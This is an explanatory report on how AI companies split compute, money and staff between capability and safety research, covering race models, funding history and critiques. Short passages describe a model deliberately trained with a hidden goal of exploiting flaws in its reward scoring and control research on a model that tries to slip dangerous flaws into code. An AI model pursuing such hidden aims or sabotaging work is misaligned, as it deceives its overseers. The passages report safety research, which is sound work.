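# Funding safety research inside AI companies: how money, computing power and people are divided between making AI stronger and making it safe

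## What is being funded, and from which budget

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety researchers there share a budget and a stock of specialised chips with the people making the models stronger, and the company's leaders decide how much each group gets. Safety budgets come out of the companies' overall spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on these in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's chips and spending. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip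 Users explorer*.

### Capability research and three lines of safety research

Capability research is work meant to make AI models stronger. It includes experiments on algorithms and training data as well as the training of new models. A team trying to make a model better at long programming tasks is doing capability research, and so is the team that trains the model on many thousands of chips.

People disagree about where safety research begins and ends, partly because some work helps make AI both stronger and safer. Training models on people's preferences between answers, for instance, was for some years a safety project and is now an ordinary step in making a commercial chatbot. Most arguments about safety budgets concern interpretability, auditing and control, whose aims are easier to state.

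Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings in order to explain or predict its behaviour. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but its makers can't tell why it answers as it does by reading those numbers. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a second network to break the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, into millions of separate patterns. Many of the patterns matched ideas that a person would recognise. One became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up. When the researchers forced that pattern to a high level, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge, which showed that the pattern helped cause the model to talk about it.

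Auditing research develops methods that let a company or an outsider test a model's behavior and goals, including any that are hidden, and check claims about the model. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, one group trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting faults in the scoring system that had rewarded it during training. Four other teams tried to discover this goal. The three that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

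Control research is work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if their aims turn out to be bad. It guards against failure in the other two lines of research, since a company may look for a hidden aim and miss it. In a 2023 project, Redwood Research, a non-profit in California, asked whether a company could get useful programming work out of a model that was trying to slip dangerous flaws into the code. The answer is useful even when nobody knows whether the model can be trusted.

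### From donors to company teams

Early safety research needed almost no equipment. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a handful of institutes, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, used philosophical argument and mathematics and relied largely on gifts and grants. From the mid-2010s, one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supplied much of the field's money. In March 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

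By about 2020 many researchers had concluded that powerful AI would come from very large neural networks, and that safety work should therefore use such networks. Few organisations could afford to train them, so safety researchers joined the companies that could, and those companies set up safety teams. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a large new safety team and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, but dissolved the team in May 2024.

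Outside groups still do a good deal of safety research, and several governments now run their own institutes, but they work on a much smaller scale than the companies. The $9.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in 2021 would cover about two hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### What a safety team needs

A safety team inside a company needs money, staff, compute and access to the company's unreleased models. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, and companies measure it in chip-hours or in money.

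Access to a company's models is the hardest thing for an outsider to buy. The company's own staff work with new models before customers do, and a test that starts after release is too late to affect the decision to release. Depth of access also matters. In the hidden-aim experiment, the only team that failed was the one limited to conversing with the model, though four teams is a small sample.

A company can approve a generous safety budget and still lack the people to spend it, because safety staff are scarce and move between companies. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left within a few months. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's safety work, went to Anthropic after complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, followed him to Anthropic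 in January 2026, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026).

AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 totaled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for running models. The remaining 30% covered everything else, including salaries, offices and legal bills. The breakdown relies partly on company projections reported in the press in December 2025, so the exact shares may be off, but compute would still be the largest item even if the error were large.

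Compute is also the hardest input for a company to increase quickly. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in a May 2026 episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 2026) that nobody can order a gigawatt of chips for delivery next week, and that a company that buys too much goes out of business, according to Sozai's transcript, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026 and still did not have enough computing power to meet demand. A company's stock of chips is therefore nearly fixed in any given month, so giving more to one team means giving less to another team or to customers.

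When a safety team asks for chips, the company can estimate the revenue those chips would earn elsewhere, but it is hard to put a dollar value on the safety team's work. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, which is a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. That is an average, and the last hour of chip time given to a safety team might have earned more or less.

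### What the chips do

AI companies use their chips in four broad ways. A final training run produces the version of a model that the company releases. Research experiments come before it: smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, tests of ideas that mostly fail, and whole models that are never released. Internal use means running finished or nearly finished models for the company's own staff, who use them to write code and help with research. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running models for paying customers and users of free products. R&D compute is the compute used for research and training rather than for serving customers.

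Safety research draws mostly on the experimental part of the budget, for work such as training a network to find patterns inside a model or building a model with a hidden aim. Some safety work happens during final training, when developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety researchers also use the company's models as assistants, as other employees do.

The final training run is a small part of R&D spending, though public discussion of AI costs tends to focus on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies whose figures allowed it. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

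| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They divided the number of arithmetic operations that went into each released model by the speed at which a chip works in practice to get the chip-hours. They then multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price, which they assumed to be mostly between $1.50 and $3. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it.

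These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose final run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million; without that family of models, the company's share drops to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. The OpenAI figure covers a year in which the company spent about a seventh of what it committed to for 2026. The main finding still holds, since even the highest of the three shares is under a quarter.

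A safety team that wants more chips usually competes with capability experiments, and need not take chips from the run that produces the next flagship model. At OpenAI in 2024, about nine-tenths of R&D spending went to things other than such runs, much of it to experiments that a manager can shrink, delay or cancel one at a time.

The safety share is the part of a stated total that goes to safety research. That total can be R&D compute, all compute, staff or spending, so a percentage means little unless the total is named. In 2024, ten per cent of OpenAI's spending on final training runs would have been about $50 million, ten per cent of its R&D compute about $500 million, and ten per cent of all its compute, including what it used to serve customers, about $680 million. The last figure is based on the $6.8 billion total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

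### Who gets the chips

In outline, the company holds a common pool of chips, teams ask for part of it, and a few senior people decide which requests to grant.

Rao said Anthropic has held daily meetings to divide compute among model development, internal use and customers. Each team explains what it would do with the chips, and the group then debates the return. Because Anthropic can run most kinds of work on most of its chips, it can change the division at short notice. Rao also said that the compute Anthropic gives its own employees could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if it went to customers. The company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. This protects research from being displaced by sales, but a safety project may still have to compete with capability projects for compute within model development.

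Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", The Irish Times reported. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas receive compute, and has had to rank some 300 internal projects, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). People close to the company told the reporters that researchers outside the work on language models often had requests refused, or received too little compute to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to study how models could go on learning after training, left in January 2026 after the leadership rejected appeals for more chips and staff. Chen disputed this account and said that long-term, foundational research takes up most of the company's compute. Both accounts may be accurate, since a large research total can still leave many projects with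 very little. The complaints came mainly from people working on video, images and new learning methods, so they are only indirect evidence about safety teams. But they suggest that when projects compete for the same compute, those that won't improve the next release, including much safety research, are at a disadvantage.

Customer demand can also leave fewer resources for research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

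At Google and Meta, the parent company first decides how many chips its AI division gets. That division competes for them with advertising and recommendation systems and, at Google, with outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's share at slightly under half of Google's total, as a best guess. A DeepMind safety team's share therefore depends on how Google divides its chips and then on how DeepMind divides its portion, and the team can influence at most the second decision.

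Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Anthropic pays for this compute but may be unable to move it to research. Epoch AI estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Measuring safety's share of all compute would therefore count chips that safety researchers may be unable to use.

Anyone who sets a safety budget under these conditions, or judges one from outside, has a series of decisions to make:

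1. Whether safety research is something the company cannot do without, to be paid for ahead of other claims, or one project among many.
2. Which work to count as safety research.
3. How to measure what the company spends on it now, and against which total.
4. How large the share should be, and who gives up compute to provide it.
5. How to divide the budget among interpretability, auditing and control.
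6. How to keep managers from moving the allocation elsewhere when a product launch is near.
7. What the company should report about the split, who should check the report, and whether governments should require either.
8. Which work to leave to donors, governments and other funders outside the company.

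## The case for treating safety research as core infrastructure, and the case against

A company that treats safety research as core infrastructure funds it the way it funds electricity or network security. Every quarter, it assigns chips and staff to safety before dividing the rest among other projects. Alternatively, a company can have safety teams compete for resources project by project, as researchers at OpenAI compete for computing credits. Each safety project then gets what the company's leaders think it is worth to the company.

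People who favour special treatment for safety research argue that companies left to themselves spend too little on it, and that late research is worth less than early research. Economic theory supports the claim about underspending. The claim about timing rests more on how the research has gone so far.

### Why a company may spend too little

Suppose $100 million of research would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, only $50 million of which would fall on the company paying for the research. Society as a whole would come out $900 million ahead, but the company would lose $50 million. Economists call the other $950 million of harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The company's share of the harm is smallest in the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

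Competition makes this worse, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't also speed up work on the next model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how underspending can spread. When one company cuts its spending on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to make cuts too. The cuts can continue until winning is barely worth it, even counting the winner's gains in reputation, data, hardware and talent.

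*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for early profits, the externality (most of the harm would fall on other people), and competition between companies. A company with no rivals would still face the first two.

### A race model, step by step

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the problem into a small mathematical model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

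- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When it is small, a team can gain a lot of ground by taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

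Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all the teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the races it would have won anyway, which it wins with probability 1/*n*, are now riskier by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

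The team keeps cutting safety while the gain exceeds the loss, and stops when the two are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The teams skimp on safety whenever *µ* < *en* and otherwise choose complete safety.

If two companies with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 both start at complete safety, either can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51% by lowering its safety by 0.01. The better chance of winning adds 0.01 to its expected payoff and the added risk subtracts 0.005, so it lowers its safety. Its rival reasons the same way. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where a further cut of 0.01 would increase the payoff by 0.005 and reduce it by the same amount. The race now ends in disaster half the time. Each company still wins half the races, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

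The same formula gives very different results for other values:

| Companies (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Safety level (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race can become more dangerous when companies know more about each other's capabilities or their own. If the two companies in the example each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a company that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. The chance is still two thirds if each also learns the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival must cut safety to stay ahead.

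The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single race with one finish line, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can lose the lead and regain it. The model also assumes that safety work only slows a company down, though some of it makes the product better. The condition for skimping still applies to AI companies, and it shows that two companies can both want a safe outcome and still cut safety until they are worse off.

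### What newer models add

A later model, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), is closer to a real budget. Competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. The paper examines how the price of compute changes that division.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to bring catastrophe.

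They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it.

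Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. More resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than that, because each has room to spend on safety as well as speed, but they make AGI more dangerous when there are more firms. Nobody has good enough estimates of the payoffs to know which case describes the industry today.

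In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A protected safety budget can help make that commitment convincing. Rivals would have no reason to believe in a budget that managers could quietly cut before a launch, so it wouldn't lead them to slow down.

Faster safety research may not be enough to end a race between AI firms. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at each moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They show that if this risk grows in proportion to how far ahead the AI is, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even when safety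 methods improve almost as fast as AI can. Besides better safety research, the firms may need a way to agree on a slower pace.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead competing firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are closely related. But a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experience.

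*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave as the race models predict. Participants played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they tended to match their rivals' choices from the previous round. A game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, because a board has lawyers, investors and a reputation to think about. There is therefore a strong case that companies underspend on safety, but the evidence for how much is weak.

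### What early and steady funding buys

The argument about timing, that safety research may be finished too late, would apply even to a company with no rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted a test that, like an MRI scan of a patient, could reveal a wide range of problems in an AI model, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, and his estimate for interpretability was right, the test would arrive at least three years after the first models that needed it.

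Amodei wanted to speed up interpretability research and give it more time. He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, aiming to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to get interpretability ready.

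These dates were one person's estimates, and Amodei had a commercial interest in the subject, but his concern about the speed of AI progress has held up well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

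Whether a company can make up for lost time by spending more later depends on how much of the research must happen in sequence. Interpretability has involved long series of steps that had to happen in order. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found individual units in image-recognition networks that responded to things such as cars and wheels. When Anthropic's team turned to language models in 2021, most of the units seemed to mix many unrelated ideas, which held up progress until researchers borrowed a method from signal processing to separate them. Researchers used that method to find the patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They then began to trace how patterns work together, for example how a model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A larger budget might have shortened each stage,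 but researchers still had to find the patterns before they could trace the connections between them.

The argument for starting early is stronger for the industry than for any one company, because a company that starts late can read what others have published. But if every company waits, there will be no published work to read. Sustained effort matters too. OpenAI's 2023 safety team lasted ten months, which is very little time for research in which one obstacle can hold everyone up. Early results also have longer to be useful, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that they protect against more of the remaining risk.

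Safety tools also have to be ready in time. Talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive; Amodei compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists. A company needs a better test by the time it first uses the model itself, which may be well before it sells the model to customers. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, so a model with a hidden aim could do damage inside the company before any customer had access to it.

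Some of the research also needs the most capable models, known as frontier models. In *The Checklist*, an Anthropic safety researcher wrote that the company's ability to do its safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". Some problems may appear only in very capable models, and a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude-powered agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A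 team with access only to small models would not have discovered this problem.

This is a good reason to pay for some safety research inside AI companies, though much of it can happen elsewhere. Amodei thought researchers could study many parts of interpretability without huge amounts of compute. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) called for a wide range of public and private organisations to support the field.

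Safety work is most like infrastructure when it is part of daily operations. An automated reviewer at Anthropic now checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. In the company's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. This is close to ordinary quality control, but it becomes a safety measure when an AI model has written most of the code. The protection would end as soon as the company stopped paying for it. Interpretability also needs continued funding, because a map of the patterns in one model doesn't describe the next.

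Such work also crosses departments. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals for preventing the theft and misuse of its models, for keeping the models from causing harm on their own, and for public policy. It expects many of these goals to need large efforts across the whole company. Having individual teams bid for chips is poorly suited to such work, since no single team gets the benefit or can do the job alone.

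### Customers already pay for reliability

Business customers don't want models that invent figures, leak data or delete files, so AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent this. Interpretability may also attract customers. Amodei pointed out that lenders can't use opaque models for some mortgage decisions, because the law requires them to explain those decisions. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in it themselves. If he was right, part of the safety budget will grow without any special protection.

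But customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. They have much less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers, and a criminal customer may want a model that causes it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector* mentions people using Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to create malware and in the theft of Mexican government data. The victims in such cases are often not customers. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, thinks Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products. Both kinds of harm can affect people who have no contract with the company.

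Customers also can't pay to remove a fault that neither they nor the company can see. A model with a hidden aim might be an excellent product as long as it behaved well. A company can therefore pay for ordinary reliability from its product budget and reserve protected funding for work that customers wouldn't notice was missing, such as searching for hidden aims.

### Safety research may need people more than chips

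If safety teams lack researchers and good ideas, giving them more chips will achieve little. People who want the field to grow lend this objection some support. Amodei, for example, called for many more independent and academic researchers to work on interpretability. Safety staff are also scarce inside the companies.

AI agents have weakened the objection, because a company can now get some research labour by spending on compute. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reported that employees working with AI had far more ideas than the company could pursue, which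 suggests that a shortage of ideas is not always what limits research.

But the low price is also an argument against a very large compute budget. Ten per cent of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, about $500 million, would have paid for almost 28,000 projects at $18,000 each. Safety researchers don't have 28,000 problems with clear scores. In Anthropic's experiment, humans chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and many important questions, such as whether a model is hiding something, are hard to score. Other safety experiments cost far more, especially those that train large models, so $18,000 shouldn't be taken as the average. The low price still suggests that a company should protect the jobs of the people who choose the problems and judge the answers, as well as their chips.

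Cheap AI labour also raises a doubt about funding safety research early, since a company might prefer to wait until better models can do years of the work in weeks. But the same models will speed up capability research, and the company would need ways of checking them before it could trust them with safety research.

### Companies may use better safety to take more risk

Even successful safety research could lose some of its value if the company responds by taking more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. It is different from spillover, in which safety work directly makes a model more capable.

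*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which a company chooses how safe and how capable to make its AI, and more of one means less of the other. A safety breakthrough lets the company build a safer system that is just as capable. But the company can instead build a more capable and riskier system than before, to beat its competitors.

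Suppose a company will accept a 10% chance of a serious accident, and a new monitoring method would cut that chance to 5%. The company could keep its plans unchanged and have the lower risk. Or it could give the AI more freedom, or release a stronger model sooner, until the chance was back at 10%. In the second case, the research would have produced a better product but no extra safety.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains when this is likely. The research group built the app with Trager. A company that cares somewhat about safety gives up some performance for it, so it can respond to a small safety improvement by taking more risk. A company that cares little about safety may already be near its maximum performance. It then has almost nothing to gain from extra risk, so the same improvement makes its systems safer. In the model, small safety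 improvements can therefore do the least good at the more careful companies, where only large improvements are certain to help.

Safety research is still useful despite this. As Modeling Cooperation notes, people who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets may take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition could make the effect stronger in AI. But in the model, a breakthrough leaves the world in more danger than before only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. And a company can't stay at its maximum performance for long if new research keeps raising that limit.

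Whether safety research reduces risk depends partly on how a company uses the results. If the company sets a fixed limit on risk and releases the strongest model that fits within it, better safety methods let it release stronger models at the same level of risk. To reduce risk, it also has to lower the limit as its methods improve, and that decision is made outside the research budget. Someone judging a safety budget should therefore ask what the company did after its last safety advance as well as how much it spent.

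### A safety team can lend respectability to a race

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They wrote that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and public support while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests.

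Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had organised the statement. The signers included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart. Some were safety researchers, and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. According to the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, they shared a fear of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", but such a mixed group can't have shared one view of how much safety research a company should fund. The center also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its promises to pause development on its own if necessary.

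*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that safety researchers had been among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its history. Many of its early employees came from their community, and it had a safety team before it had a product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew now considered Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe. The objection is that a safety team may add to the danger it studies if talented people join the company because of it and their presence helps the company raise money and build stronger models.

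An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and a careful company can also succeed commercially. Access to frontier models is another argument for this position, since a safety researcher at a company that has fallen behind can't study the most capable ones. Anthropic also says that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

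The disagreement depends largely on how rivals would respond. If they would carry on regardless, a careful company that dropped out would give up its influence and access to frontier models for little gain. If they would slow down when a competitor did, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their model, then a company that abandons a promise to pause loses a chance to slow them down. Joining the race can also increase the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a third company raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. That calculation assumes the new company is as willing to cut safety as the others, but Anthropic's founders believed theirs would be more careful.

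A government AI project could provide access to frontier models without relying on a private company to stay ahead, but it would need enough chips and staff to build advanced models of its own. Dziuda and her co-authors also consider a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they find that it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful.

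The signers' complaint gives someone setting a safety budget a reason not to treat safety spending as proof that a company is safe, but a much weaker reason to spend less. A company that closed its safety team would lose some of its reputation. It would still have the same chips, customers and competitors, and fewer people would be looking for faults in its models.

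## Deciding which work counts as safety research

A company that reserves compute for safety has to decide which projects may use it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of how an AI company might divide its compute. The company puts 64% into research that makes its models more capable, 4% into other research and 4% into classifiers, which watch for misuse. Nearly all the rest serves customers or sits idle. If only the "other research" counts as safety, the safety share of research compute is 4 parts in 68, or about 6%. Counting the classifiers too raises it to 8 parts in 72, or about 11%, with no change in how the company uses its compute.

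### Safety work that makes models stronger

The main difficulty is that safety work can make AI more capable, and capability work can make it safer. Training on human feedback is the best-known case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write as a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network learned to predict these choices, and the researchers trained the robot to score highly on its predictions. After about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip. The method was meant to improve safety by having the system learn what people want, which makes it less likely to pursue a badly written goal.

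OpenAI then applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The new models also invented facts less often. At the end of that year, OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT.

Training chatbots on human feedback made them both better behaved and saleable. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that others would soon have found such a simple method anyway, and that researchers needed basic methods working before they could study harder problems. But ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money and many competitors into AI. The net effect on safety is a matter of judgement, because nobody can know how those years would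 have gone without the method. A company setting a safety budget faces a narrower question, whether to classify a project by what its researchers intended or by what its results do. Work on human feedback was intended as safety research, but judged by its results it was at least partly capability research.

Interpretability research can also help make AI stronger. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has already mentioned Marta Kowalski, they help the model predict "Kowalski" after the next "Marta". Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues used this skill to test an alternative design for language models that needed less computation on long texts. Existing versions did badly, so the researchers built a component that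 could do the task. A small model that combined this component with two layers of the standard kind predicted text somewhat better than a standard model of the same size. That gain came from a finding that Anthropic's team had published to explain how models work.

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues against the habit of describing safety work as separate from capability work or in conflict with it, and suggests projects that advance both. This may be good advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it is a weaker argument for using protected compute on these projects, since a product team already has a reason to fund them.

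Ideas from safety work can also help capability research before anyone runs an experiment. People who worry about AI sometimes discuss how it might advance because they assume capability researchers have already thought of everything they could say. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, thinks this is a mistake. A complex problem offers many promising lines of thought, so an outsider may find one that the specialists have missed. A safety team's blog post could therefore speed up capability research without using any compute.

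### An attempt to find the border with data

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tried to use measurement to separate safety from general ability. The title refers to their concern that a company could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's scores into one number using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. This number accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in scores, so they treated it as a measure of general ability. They then ranked the models by this number and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means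 they have no consistent relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, both had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. A company could expect to improve both scores just by training a stronger model. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making biological, chemical and cyber weapons and counts less knowledge as safer, the correlation was about −0.9. Stronger models tended to have more of this dangerous knowledge, so ordinary progress would make the problem worse. On whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the measure used. One common measure rose almost in step with general ability, while another hardly did.

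Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should have goals that are measurably separate from general gains in capability. This is useful advice for choosing a safety team's target, because a team that spends a year raising a TruthfulQA score may only bring forward an improvement that would have come with the next model anyway.

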